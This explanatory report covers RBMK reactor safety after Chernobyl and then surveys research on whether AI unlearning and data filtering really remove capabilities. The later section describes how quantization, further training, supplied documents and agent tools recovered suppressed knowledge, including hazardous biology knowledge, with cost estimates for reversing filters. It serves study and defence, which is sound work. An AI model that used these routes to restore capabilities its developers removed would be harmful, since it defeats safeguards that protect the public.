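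The advisers therefore questioned whether the ORM was a suitable safety measure. They also noted that better rods would have solved only part of the problem. Rods that start at the edge of the core, where there are few neutrons, take effect late even if they never add reactivity. The same rods had to control the total power, even out its distribution and stop the reactor in an emergency, so an operator who withdrew nearly all of them to keep the reactor running gave up much of their ability to stop it.

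### The 1983 measurements and what followed

Engineers found the positive scram effect experimentally in November and December 1983, while starting up new reactors at Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl 4. The start-up commissions proposed three possible remedies: limiting how far operators could withdraw the manual rods, changing the rods so that no water remained below them, and cooling the control channels with a thin film of water instead of a full column.

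The Kurchatov Institute warned that the effect could occur in a fairly ordinary situation. If a plant lost one of its two turbines and reduced the reactor to half power, xenon would lower the ORM and distort the vertical power shape until the peak was about 1.9 times the average. A scram could then add reactivity. The institute thought a more thorough analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". It asked for the rods to be redesigned and for transients and accidents to be carefully analysed using the rods' measured behaviour. Until that work was complete, it wanted the rules to limit how many rods could be fully withdrawn.

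The design institute replied in February 1984 with a limit of 150 fully withdrawn rods, with the others at least 0.5 m into the core. This would have helped somewhat, because there would have been fewer water columns and rods already 0.5 m in would have had a head start of just over a second.

But the limit was weak, because it required the remaining rods to be inserted only a short way. If 150 of the 187 upper rods were fully out and the other 37 were each 0.5 m into the core, those 37 would contribute 18.5 m of absorber in total, less than the length of four full rods. The Soviet commission puts the ORM that the limit would have allowed at 3 to 5, well below the existing minimum of 15 and below the 7 at which the later calculations found positive reactivity for eight seconds. A scram from such a state would still have raised reactivity in the lowest 1.2 m of the core. The limit could have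 usefully supplemented the 15-rod minimum, but it did not exclude the dangerous states on its own.

The design institute told the other organisations and all the RBMK plants that it intended to introduce the restriction, but it never did. None of the other proposals from 1983 and 1984 took effect before the accident. The operating procedures stayed the same, and nobody explained to the staff how the ORM affected a scram.

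The designers may have suspected the problem much earlier. The commission cites their February 1977 proposal to drive the shortened rods up into the bottom of the core on an emergency signal, and describes it as a way to offset the reactivity that the other rods added. Most RBMK units, including Chernobyl 4, did not adopt it.

The IAEA's advisers attribute the inaction to an apparently widespread view that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise. That view was hard to defend, because a reactor could reach those conditions from permitted operation without any operator error. The commission describes a reactor running at full power with an ORM of 26, as the rules allowed, when a fault makes the automatic system cut the power to 200 to 300 MW. About an hour later, xenon could have brought the ORM below 15. Any attempt to shut the reactor down after that, by the operators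 or the automatic system, could have led to an accident like Chernobyl.

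## How were the reactors changed, and how do rules treat a coefficient that varies?

After the accident, Soviet engineers reduced the RBMK's void coefficient from nearly +5β to about +1β by adding absorbers to the core and using more enriched fuel. They also set operating limits to keep the reactor out of the states where it had been most dangerous, and they rebuilt the shutdown system. The coefficient is still positive and still varies with the condition of the core, so the plants have to keep measuring it. Regulators of other reactor types have a similar task, because coefficients commonly change with fuel age, temperature or coolant chemistry.

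The table lists the main changes, as advisers to the IAEA and a group of Soviet experts reported them in 1992.

| | Before the accident | After the changes | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional absorbers in an older core | 1 in Chernobyl 4 | 80 to 90 | smaller void coefficient |
| Uranium-235 in new fuel | 1.8% or 2% | 2.4% | smaller void coefficient, and reactivity to offset the absorbers |
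| ORM in steady operation | 26 to 30 rods | 43 to 48 rods | smaller void coefficient, better shutdown |
| Lowest power for steady operation | no limit | 700 MW | no running at low power |
| Water below a withdrawn rod | 1.25 m | none | no positive scram effect |
| Full insertion of the ordinary rods | 18 seconds | 12 seconds | faster shutdown |
| Separate fast shutdown system | none | 24 rods in under 2.5 seconds | faster shutdown |

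The advisers said that nearly all of this came from Soviet officials, and did not claim to have checked it. Measurements at the plants later provided better evidence on the void coefficient.

### Making the coefficient smaller

The Soviet experts describe two steps in the reduction. The plants first installed the absorbers and raised the ORM, which brought the coefficient down to +1β. They then began converting every reactor to 2.4% fuel.

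The first step reversed what years of normal running had done to the core. The straight line drawn earlier through the Leningrad 1 measurements gives a rough estimate of about 0.030β per absorber, so 80 to 90 absorbers would lower the coefficient by 2.4 to 2.7β. A core that started at +5β would still be above +2β, and the higher ORM would have to account for the rest of the reduction. The absorbers probably contributed less than this estimate, because burnup caused part of the change at Leningrad.

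These absorbers also took up about 5% of the channels, which could have held fuel, and they captured neutrons all the time. The richer fuel made up for the loss. It also lowered the void coefficient further, because the water absorbed a smaller share of the slow neutrons.

A void coefficient of +1β is still positive, but its effect is very different from that of +5β. If it stayed constant from all water to all steam, losing all the water could add no more than 1β, the point at which prompt neutrons alone sustain the chain reaction. A lower void coefficient also makes the fast power coefficient more negative. In measurements that Soviet engineers made before the accident, the fast power coefficient was −4 × 10⁻⁴β per megawatt when the void coefficient was around −0.3β, and +0.6 × 10⁻⁴β per megawatt when it was +5β. A straight line between these points crosses zero at a void coefficient of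 about +4.3β. At +1β, the line gives a power coefficient of about −2.9 × 10⁻⁴β per megawatt, so an accidental rise of 100 MW would remove about 0.03β and tend to stop itself. All these measurements were taken above half of full power, so the line cannot be relied on below that.

The IAEA's advisers warned that the benefit of richer fuel would last only if the plants did not use it to extend burnup. Fuel that stayed in the core longer would end up with less uranium-235 and more plutonium-239, and the coefficient would rise again. The plants had a strong incentive to extend burnup, because going from 2% to 2.4% adds 4 kg of uranium-235 to each tonne of fuel, enough for roughly another 4,000 megawatt-days per tonne at the rate RBMK fuel uses it early in life. After their earlier move from 1.8% to 2%, the plants had extended burnup and the coefficient had returned to near +5β.

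Later RBMK fuel contained erbium, a burnable absorber, which captures neutrons strongly when the fuel is new and is used up as it does so. It holds down the surplus reactivity of fresh fuel without occupying a channel of its own. Researchers at the Kurchatov Institute were publishing on such absorbers by 1991, and *Influence of burnable absorbers on the dehydration effect of an RBMK reactor* (Fedosov, 1993) covers how they affect what happens when the core loses its water.

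Erbium suits the RBMK well because one of its isotopes, erbium-167, captures neutrons best at a little under 0.5 electronvolts. When the water is gone and neutrons reach the fuel with slightly more energy, plutonium-239 undergoes more fission, but the erbium also captures more neutrons, which offsets part of the increase. However, the erbium is used up while plutonium accumulates. An RBMK can tolerate this because continual refuelling keeps some fairly new fuel in the core, although the coefficient then depends on the mix of new and old fuel.

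Russia once considered replacing old RBMKs with a modified design, the MKER-1000. According to the World Nuclear Association, it would have differed mainly in the spacing of its graphite lattice and in having passive safety systems. Changing the spacing could have addressed a more basic cause of the positive void coefficient than changing the fuel or absorbers. The resulting reduction in the coefficient would also have been harder to undo, because operators cannot change the spacing of the channels from day to day. Instead, pressurized-water reactors have replaced the two oldest RBMKs at Leningrad.

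### Keeping the reactor out of dangerous states

Raising the ORM reduced the void coefficient and also meant that the ORM could fall further before a scram worked badly. In the Soviet commission's example from before the accident, a fault cut the power of a reactor with an ORM of 26, and xenon brought the ORM below 15 about an hour later. The same loss of about 11 rods from an ORM of 43 would leave about 32. When the Soviet experts compared the old and new shutdown systems, they assumed an ORM of 30 for the modified reactor, twice the old minimum. They presumably regarded 30 as the lowest value it should reach.

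Operators need to know the current ORM to stay above the limit, so new software calculated it and displayed it on the control panel. The post-accident programme of improvements also called for a device that would shut the reactor down automatically if the ORM fell to its limit. The device matters more than the display because it does not depend on an operator noticing a number and acting on it under pressure to keep the reactor running. The plants also introduced a two-key system to prevent anyone from bypassing the emergency protection while the reactor was at power.

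Operating instructions now set a minimum of 700 MW for steady operation, about 22% of full power. This excludes steady operation at 200 MW, the power at which the Chernobyl test began, but a reactor still passes through lower powers when it starts up and shuts down. The minimum also allows operation between 700 and 1,600 MW, a range that the pre-accident measurements of the coefficients did not cover, so a claim about the coefficient there needs newer measurements or sound calculations.

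The plants were also told to avoid running with the water entering the core close to boiling, because a small disturbance could then produce a lot of steam near the bottom of the core. A lower void coefficient reduces the harm such a disturbance can do if someone breaks this rule.

### Stopping the reaction sooner

Engineers replaced the manual control rods with rods that have a longer absorbing section and leave no water at the bottom of the channel when fully withdrawn. Changes to the drives cut the time for full insertion from 18 to 12 seconds, which raised the average speed from about 0.4 to 0.6 m per second. According to the Soviet experts, the new rods and drives together made the shutdown system several times more effective in the first few seconds.

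The separate fast system improves speed more. Its 24 rods move through gas instead of a full column of water, while a thin film of water cools the channel wall. They enter the core in less than 2.5 seconds, an average of at least 2.8 m per second if they travel its full height. In tests at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987 and 1988, the fast rods introduced more than 2β of negative reactivity within that time. The old rods, with an ORM of 15, had introduced less than 1β in six seconds.

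The designers gave the fast shutdown system 2β so that it could cover the reactivity added by a complete loss of coolant. This is enough only because other changes had already lowered the void effect. In cores before the accident, losing all the coolant could add 4 to 5β, and the fast system would have covered at most half of that. If operators let the void coefficient rise far enough, the system would become inadequate even if its rods worked as designed.

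Three research groups used their computer models of the accident to test the modified reactor. Their results for the accident itself differed widely, with the calculated power surge after the scram ranging from 3.5 to about 80 times the initial power. With the new properties of the core and rods, the reactor shut down quickly enough in all three models. This agreement is reassuring because the models otherwise differed so much. However, none of them had reproduced the power rise about three seconds into the scram, when the instruments at Chernobyl signalled that the power was too high and rising too fast, so the measured performance of the fast rods is stronger evidence.

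### How plants measure the coefficient today

Seven RBMKs still operate, all in Russia: units 3 and 4 at Leningrad, 3 and 4 at Kursk, and 1 to 3 at Smolensk. The World Nuclear Association expects the last to close by the mid-2030s, according to its outlook report *Russia*, which gives figures for 1 October 2026.

The void coefficients of RBMKs have to stay between 0 and 1β, according to a 2024 paper on uncertainties in measuring them by Prokhorov, Ivanov and colleagues at the Russian research institute for nuclear plant operation. The range excludes negative values because a sudden collapse of steam would then add reactivity.

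To measure the coefficient, engineers slightly increase or reduce the flow of feedwater, the cooler water that replaces water that left as steam. Less feedwater means more steam in the core. If the coefficient is positive, the extra steam adds reactivity, and the automatic control rods move in to cancel it. The engineers calculate how much reactivity the rods removed, and so how much the steam added. More feedwater has the opposite effect, and the rods move out.

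If the reactor is in balance before and after the disturbance, all the contributions must add up to zero:

(void coefficient × change in steam fraction) + rod contribution + (fuel temperature effect × change in power) = 0.

In an example with invented figures for the disturbance, the steam fraction rises by 0.05, the rods remove 0.035β of reactivity, and power settles 10 MW higher. Prokhorov and colleagues give the fuel temperature effect as −3.3 × 10⁻⁴β per megawatt, so the hotter fuel removes another 0.0033β. To balance both effects, the steam must have added 0.0383β, which makes the void coefficient 0.0383β/0.05, or about +0.77β. In the real calculation, engineers weight the change in steam by the square of the local neutron density.

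They also need to know how much reactivity a given movement of the rods removes. To find out, they drive the automatic rods a short way into the core, which takes 1.5 to 2 seconds, and calculate the dip in reactivity from the fall in power. The dip understates the rods' effect, because the fuel has already begun to cool and this adds some reactivity back. Leaving out small imbalances at the start and end, the correction is

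rod contribution = measured dip / (1 − f × ΔWₜ/ΔW₁).

Here ΔWₜ is the fall in power when reactivity is at its lowest, ΔW₁ is the fall after power has settled, and f allows for heat output changing more slowly than the fission rate. If f × ΔWₜ/ΔW₁ is 0.1, for example, a measured dip of −0.039β means the rods contributed −0.043β.

Engineers repeat the feedwater disturbance several times and fit one coefficient to all the results. The coefficient should be the same whether they increase or reduce the flow, but in practice it differed. Moiseev and Balygin (2010), in *Improvements in the procedure of determining the void reactivity coefficient*, proposed a different way to process the data that greatly reduced this difference and cut the relative error many times over.

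Prokhorov and colleagues list further sources of uncertainty. An expert has to choose the moments at which to compare the steam content before and after a disturbance. Smoothing the recorded signals, or combining signals recorded at different rates, can also affect the result. They tested whether recording power every half second was frequent enough for a rod movement lasting at most two seconds. Compared with a method based on more frequent readings, the usual method gave a void coefficient that differed by no more than 0.005β, far less than the instrument error. The measured rod contribution had an instrument error of about 1%.

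The paper gives these results for the seven units, using the usual method:

| Unit | Void coefficient |
|---|---|
| Kursk 3 | 0.494 ± 0.11β |
| Kursk 4 | 0.788 ± 0.09β |
| Leningrad 3 | 0.561 ± 0.13β |
| Leningrad 4 | 0.815 ± 0.08β |
| Smolensk 1 | 0.634 ± 0.12β |
| Smolensk 2 | 0.635 ± 0.08β |
| Smolensk 3 | 0.475 ± 0.07β |

All seven values are inside the permitted range, which is good evidence that the post-accident reduction lasted for decades. But Leningrad 4 was only 0.185β below the upper limit of 1β, a little over twice the stated uncertainty. If that uncertainty is one standard deviation and errors follow the usual bell curve, there was about a 1% chance that the true value was above the limit. Recording power more often would do little to narrow the uncertainty, since the recording rate had little effect. Better estimates of the change in steam would probably help more.

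Each measurement also describes one reactor at one time, and covers only small changes around its normal amount of steam. Prokhorov and colleagues note that the result largely determines what the plant loads into the core. Plants therefore use the coefficient to manage their fuel and absorbers, and have to measure it again as the core changes.

The reactors also change as they age. Graphite slowly changes shape under irradiation, and the channels that run through it can bend. *Komsomolskaya Pravda* (2026) reported that during repairs at Smolensk 2 in 2026, workers corrected the graphite around 156 fuel channels and replaced 25 control-rod channels. Over a long life, therefore, even the core geometry that the designers had fixed needs checking.

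### Pressurized-water reactors

Other reactors also have coefficients that change sign, though the RBMK's void coefficient moved unusually far. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling in bulk, so the corresponding quantity is the moderator temperature coefficient, the change in reactivity per degree of warming of the water. Warmer water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons, which reduces reactivity. But operators dissolve boron, a strong neutron absorber, in the water to hold down the reactivity of fresh fuel. When the water expands, some of the boron leaves the core with it, which raises reactivity.

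The balance therefore depends on how much boron the water contains. Suppose, for illustration, that warming by 1 °C pushes out 0.25% of the water and that the loss of moderation lowers reactivity by 0.00028. If boron lowers reactivity by 0.12 early in the cycle, losing 0.25% of the boron adds 0.00030, and the coefficient is +0.00002 per degree. Later, when the fuel has burned and boron lowers reactivity by only 0.04, the same warming adds 0.00010 and the coefficient is −0.00018 per degree.

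In this case burnup makes the coefficient more negative, the opposite of its effect in the RBMK. A slightly positive value early in the cycle is acceptable because the fuel's temperature effect is negative and acts faster. American operating rules allow a small positive coefficient at low power in some plants and usually require it to be zero or negative at full power. They also limit how negative it may become, because an accident that cools the water adds a lot of reactivity when the coefficient is strongly negative.

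Plants usually check the positive limit after refuelling, before they go to power, when the boron concentration is near its highest. They check the negative limit towards the end of the cycle, when little boron remains. Two checks can cover a whole cycle because the coefficient changes in a predictable direction and engineers know which states give the extreme values. In the RBMK, the coefficient depended on burnup, absorbers, rod positions and power. Rod positions and power could change within hours, so measurements at the start and end of a cycle would not have covered all the combinations.

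Safety analysts also have to use the right coefficient value for each fault. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a pressurized-water reactor in Britain treats the fuel temperature, moderator and power coefficients separately and has a further section on the values used in transient analysis. The cautious choice is the most positive value the plant may reach for a fault that heats the water, and the most negative for one that cools it.

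### CANDU reactors

Canada has licensed CANDU reactors with a positive void coefficient for decades. They use heavy water both as coolant in the fuel channels and as moderator in a separate tank around them. Heavy water absorbs very few neutrons. If a pipe breaks and the coolant boils, the moderator remains and reactivity rises. Losing all the coolant can add more than 1β of reactivity.

The coefficient also varies with burnup in CANDU reactors, but it becomes less positive as plutonium builds up, whereas plutonium-239 raised it in the RBMK. The CANDU moderator is much cooler than the coolant, so without the hot coolant, neutrons reach the fuel with slightly less energy and plutonium-239 undergoes less fission. In the RBMK, the graphite moderator is much hotter than the water in the channels.

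The Canadian safety case depends on stopping the reaction before the added reactivity can do serious damage. Modern CANDU plants have two fast shutdown systems, each designed to do this on its own. One drops absorber rods into the low-pressure moderator, which offers little resistance. The other injects a liquid absorber into the moderator through separate nozzles. Each system has its own detectors and logic, so a fault in one should not disable the other. Both act within about two seconds.

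This arrangement works for a positive coefficient if the designers know how large it can become and make the shutdown systems fast enough for that value. The old RBMK's designers had not established the coefficient over the whole permitted range or analysed how fast the rods had to move. The modified RBMK, with a limit of 1β and a separate fast system, is closer to the Canadian approach, although its 12-second rods are much slower than either CANDU system.

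### What the American and international rules require

Criterion 11 comes from the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which became Appendix A to the American licensing rules (*10 CFR 50 App A*). Applicants for a construction permit must submit the plant's principal design criteria. Criterion 11 requires that, while the reactor is operating at power, "the net effect of the prompt inherent nuclear feedback characteristics" tend to counteract any fast rise in reactivity.

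"Net effect" means that one coefficient may be positive if the others outweigh it, so a pressurized-water reactor with a slightly positive moderator coefficient can comply. "Prompt" excludes slow effects. The criterion sets no minimum strength for the feedback and does not cover every state of the reactor. In practice, a plant meets the criterion through design, operating limits and measurements that together keep the coefficients within the values its designers assumed.

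The old RBMK would have failed this criterion even above half power, because engineers had measured a positive fast power coefficient there in older cores. The modified reactor might pass in that range, since its coefficient is roughly estimated at −2.9 × 10⁻⁴β per megawatt. The Soviet rule in force when Chernobyl 4 was designed covered all operating conditions, a wider scope than Criterion 11, but it allowed a positive power coefficient if the designers proved the reactor was safe with one.

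The American criteria were written for water-cooled reactors of the types already in use. A report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses American plants, concluded that slightly more than half of the criteria could apply to reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and that the rest had to be modified or replaced. The NRC has since published guidance on adapting the criteria to such reactors.

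The current international requirement covers a broader range of reactor states but addresses a different property, the stability of the neutron distribution. It is Requirement 45 of *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, the IAEA's design standard, whose present version dates from 2016. As worded in IAEA training slides (2015), it requires neutron distributions that can arise "in any state of the reactor core" to be "inherently stable". It expressly includes states after shutdown, during refuelling, and resulting from accidents that leave the core intact. Designers must also minimise the demands on the control system for keeping the neutrons properly distributed.

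Requirement 45 is therefore about how power is spread through the core, while Criterion 11 is about whether total power tends to rise or fall after a disturbance. A reactor could meet Criterion 11 but fail Requirement 45 if its total power were stable while one side of the core became hotter and the other cooler. RBMKs with a void coefficient near +5β had this problem in normal operation. Under the IAEA's wording, good control equipment would not have made up for that instability.

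Neither rule specifies how many measurements are enough. A newer American rule, eCFR's *Design requirements*, comes closer to addressing the evidence needed. It requires that analysis, testing, operating experience or a combination of them demonstrate that each required design feature meets its criteria. Designers may use calculation where a test would be too dangerous, such as for a complete loss of coolant at full power. They must still show that the calculation is sound for that state, and measurements from normal running can confirm only part of it.

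## Under what conditions have AI models regained a removed capability?

AI models have regained removed knowledge when someone stored them at lower numerical precision, trained them further, gave them a relevant document, connected them to search software, or asked the same question many times. Most of these models had gone through unlearning, which often suppresses knowledge without erasing it. Models whose developers had filtered a subject out of the training data needed much more training on the missing data to learn it, but they could still use a document that contained the missing knowledge.

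The first two conditions in the table change the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. The other three change only what surrounds the model when it runs. All five conditions vary in ordinary use, much as burnup and control rod positions did in an RBMK.

| Condition of use | What changes | Ordinary reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | how finely the computer stores each weight | running on cheaper hardware |
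| Further training | the weights themselves | adapting the model to a company's work |
| Documents in context | the text the model reads before it answers | asking about a paper or report |
| Tools and surrounding software | what the model can look up, run and remember between steps | handling longer tasks |
| Computing budget at run time | how long the model reasons and how many answers it gives | getting better answers |

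### Absent and suppressed knowledge

Knowledge is absent from a model if the weights contain no trace of it, and suppressed if the weights contain it but the model does not normally produce it. The model fails an ordinary exam in both cases, so failure does not show whether the knowledge is absent or suppressed.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a formal definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The answer is gone if

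I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the final weights would have been no different, apart from chance, had the true answer been 1949.

Researchers cannot compute this quantity for a large model, so they rely on comparisons. The most useful comparison is with a model that never saw the data. If, for example, lowering the precision of both models raises the unlearned model's score but does not change the other's, the extra knowledge must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

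Researchers can also look for removed knowledge in a model's internal activity. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained small decoders on the internal activity of unlearned models, using part of the forgotten material, and tested them on the rest. On three standard benchmarks, current unlearning methods mostly left the knowledge in the inner layers and made the output stage insensitive to it. A decoder's failure to find the knowledge is weaker evidence, since Deeb and Roger note that such probes scored poorly on one kind of unlearned model although suitable prompts could still draw out the knowledge.

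Filtering the training data should keep knowledge out of a model, but only if the filter catches every source of it. *ViroBench* (2026) tested models of genetic sequences on classifying viruses, and one whose training set contained no viral sequences was highly competitive. According to the paper, the model may have learned from remnants of viral DNA embedded in the genomes of other organisms. GPT-2, an early language model, similarly learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

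### Lower numerical precision

Developers often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether this undoes unlearning. They applied six unlearning methods to models fine-tuned on news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantized the results to 8 and 4 bits. One test gave the model the beginning of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text.

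For comparison, they also quantized the original model, which had unlearned nothing, and a model trained without the material to be forgotten. The table gives the scores on the novels, with one of the six methods as an example. Lower scores mean less memorized text.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

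At full precision, a model trained to forget a set of novels scores about the same as a model that never saw them. At 4 bits, it scores nearly as high as the original model, while the score of the model that never saw the novels barely changes. The unlearned model's weights therefore still contained the novels. For unlearning methods that tried to protect the model's other abilities, the average share of supposedly removed knowledge that the model retained rose from 21% at full precision to 83% at 4 bits.

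Rounding explains the result. In a simple scheme, the computer rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size Δ:

Δ = (largest weight in the group) / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits. Zhang and colleagues use a group whose largest weight is 200, which gives a step of 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning has moved one weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits both values round to 0, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 3.1 and 4.7, and most of the change survives. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and small changes are the ones that rounding erases.

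Gradient ascent without such protection only trains the model to get the forgotten material wrong. The resulting model still scored zero on that material at 4 bits, but it also scored zero on the material it should have kept, so the training had destroyed its usefulness.

Zhang and colleagues tried a fix that makes larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten material. When they applied it to the method in the table, the score on the novels was almost the same in full precision (16.6) as at 4 bits (16.4). But the fix also lowered the score on related knowledge that the model should have kept, which was 35.5 at 4 bits, compared with 51.3 without the fix. The fix also worked with another method, but the model's scores for truthfulness and factual recall fell almost to zero.

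Newer unlearning methods hold up better under quantization. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, including on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, although 4-bit storage made the model somewhat less useful overall. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that can be rounded to nearby values without restoring the removed knowledge. Its 4-bit model stayed close to the full-precision one, and the method achieved this by perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights.

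*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reported that, at 4 bits, the score for forgotten knowledge fell by 5.42 points on the novels but rose by 9.43 points, to 28.80, on the news articles. The news score may still be acceptable, because the comparison model of Zhang and colleagues, which had never seen the articles, scored 36.0 on the same benchmark at 4 bits. However, the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

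All of these successes are against rounding. They are no evidence that the knowledge would stay hidden if someone trained the model further.

### Further training after unlearning

If researchers retrain a model on the facts it was supposed to forget and it then answers correctly, they cannot tell whether the training brought out suppressed knowledge or taught the facts again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Since the training facts could not teach the test facts, any large gain on the test facts had to come from knowledge already in the weights.

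In the main experiment, with Meta's Llama 3 model, each run used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the test. The measure was

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

For knowledge the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods on historical dates, general exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects. Retraining still brought back much of the forgotten knowledge after more aggressive unlearning, even when one method damaged the model so badly that its accuracy on unrelated material fell to 25%.

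The recovery rate makes unlearning look somewhat worse than it is, because a model that knows nothing still answers some multiple-choice questions correctly. If the original model scored 80%, random guessing among four options would give a recovery rate of about 31% (25/80). But guessing alone could not produce a rate of 88% unless the original model also scored close to chance.

Two of the methods resisted retraining on another kind of fact, but the third failed again. Deeb and Roger taught the model randomly generated birth years for invented people, then made it unlearn them. After retraining, the recovery rate was below 35% for both of the successful methods. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so the two unlearned models did about as well as that model if the original model answered nearly all the questions correctly.

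This success may not carry over to real dangerous knowledge, because a model may store facts learned in a short extra round of training more superficially than facts that appeared throughout its original training. Several unlearning benchmarks use facts taught in such an extra round, and Deeb and Roger warn that these benchmarks may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

The researchers also checked that their test could find knowledge that had been hidden very selectively. They taught a model more birth years, with 98% accuracy, and then adjusted only its later layers so that it stopped giving some people's birth years but still gave others. Accuracy on the hidden ones fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. But a low recovery rate does not prove removal, since each fact might be hidden in a different place in the model. The test also works only for separate facts, and would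 be hard to apply to a skill such as programming, where practice on one task helps with the next.

### Further training after data filtering

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without texts on biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. A gentler version ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

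The test used harmless biology questions related to biological threats. Many of the original questions were easy to guess, and choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models performed no better than chance in that format, and their general knowledge showed no clear damage.

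The inability also lasted under training meant to undo it. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. They report substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times that of the best methods applied after training. Earlier methods had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text.

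This is probably the best evidence so far that a designed inability can last. However, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to reverse the filtering would cost under $100, assuming it takes at most 10,000 training steps. They also assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a language model, which would not be true of some attackers.

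Rathi and Radford studied how the effect of filtering training data changes with model size, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could remove a medical sentence from an otherwise useful article and keep the rest. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering worsened performance on medical text as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to a factor of about 30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

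Models regained a removed medical capability when researchers trained them on medical text, eventually matching a model trained on unfiltered data. A model that had gone through unlearning needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to catch up as the model trained with the medical tokens removed, so filtering was the more durable protection.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, filtering out viral proteins made more difference as the models grew. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and 0.071 for filtered ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. On other proteins, both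 improved by about 0.23.

Training on the missing proteins closed the gap at every model size. The two smallest models had recovered by the first check. The largest needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations), which cost $47 to $79. Its original training took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, so recovery took less than half a percent as much computation.

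In this kind of recovery, the models learned something they had lacked, because the new training supplied the same kind of data that the filter had taken out. The recovery is therefore not evidence of suppressed knowledge. The durability of a filtered model's inability depends on how much data, skill and computing someone needs to teach it the subject, and a developer can claim durability only up to a stated amount of these resources.

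Average results can also hide gaps in the filter's protection. In the largest protein model, one virus family accounted for about 77.5% of the damage to sequence prediction, and the filter made almost no difference to performance on mutation effects for some other families. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad knowledge domains than on narrow behaviours, and notes that researchers do not yet fully understand how training data produce capabilities.

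A third approach lies between filtering and unlearning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method in which texts on a chosen subject can update only certain weights, which the developer later sets to zero. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this can produce one model with the knowledge, for trusted users, and another without it, for everyone else.

### Documents in the context

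A model can use a fact it doesn't know if the fact is in the text it is reading. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The model saw only the question in the closed-book version, and it also saw the abstract in the open-book version. The filtered models did well on the open-book version because their training had removed the facts but not the ability to read.

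The researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them with the abstract at hand. The open-book result therefore shows that the filtered model could do what its user could have done alone with the same abstract. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which people can use without a model. A model that can interpret or combine documents its user could not understand would be more concerning, but this test did not measure that ability.

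Circuit breaking prevented models from answering the open-book questions, because it interferes with how the model processes the subject wherever the text comes from. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore partly covered each other's weaknesses. But no model, even with both protections, resisted further training combined with an open-book test, so a protection that holds under each condition separately can fail when someone combines them.

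Changing a model's weights cannot delete a fact from a document that the model reads later. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem for private information by placing invented personal details, such as a date of birth, in a model's weights, its prompt, or a searchable document store. When the details were in the prompt or the store, two widely used unlearning benchmarks detected no leak because they examine only the weights. The model, running with its tools, revealed the details in 22% to 86% of queries.

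### Tools and surrounding software

Yu and colleagues ran each model as an agent, in software that lets it reason in steps, call tools and read the results. K-Bench checks six places where a secret could appear, including the written reasoning, tool requests and tool results, whereas older tests check only the final answer. In one case, a filter removed a date of birth from the final answer but left it visible in a tool's result. The date came from a database rather than the model's memory, but a safety case usually covers the whole system, which did reveal the date.

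In the stricter test, the secret is in the weights, where unlearning is supposed to work. None of the 20 published methods demonstrably removed the secret. Some left it easy to obtain, some made the agent unusable, and others failed to match a model retrained without the secret.

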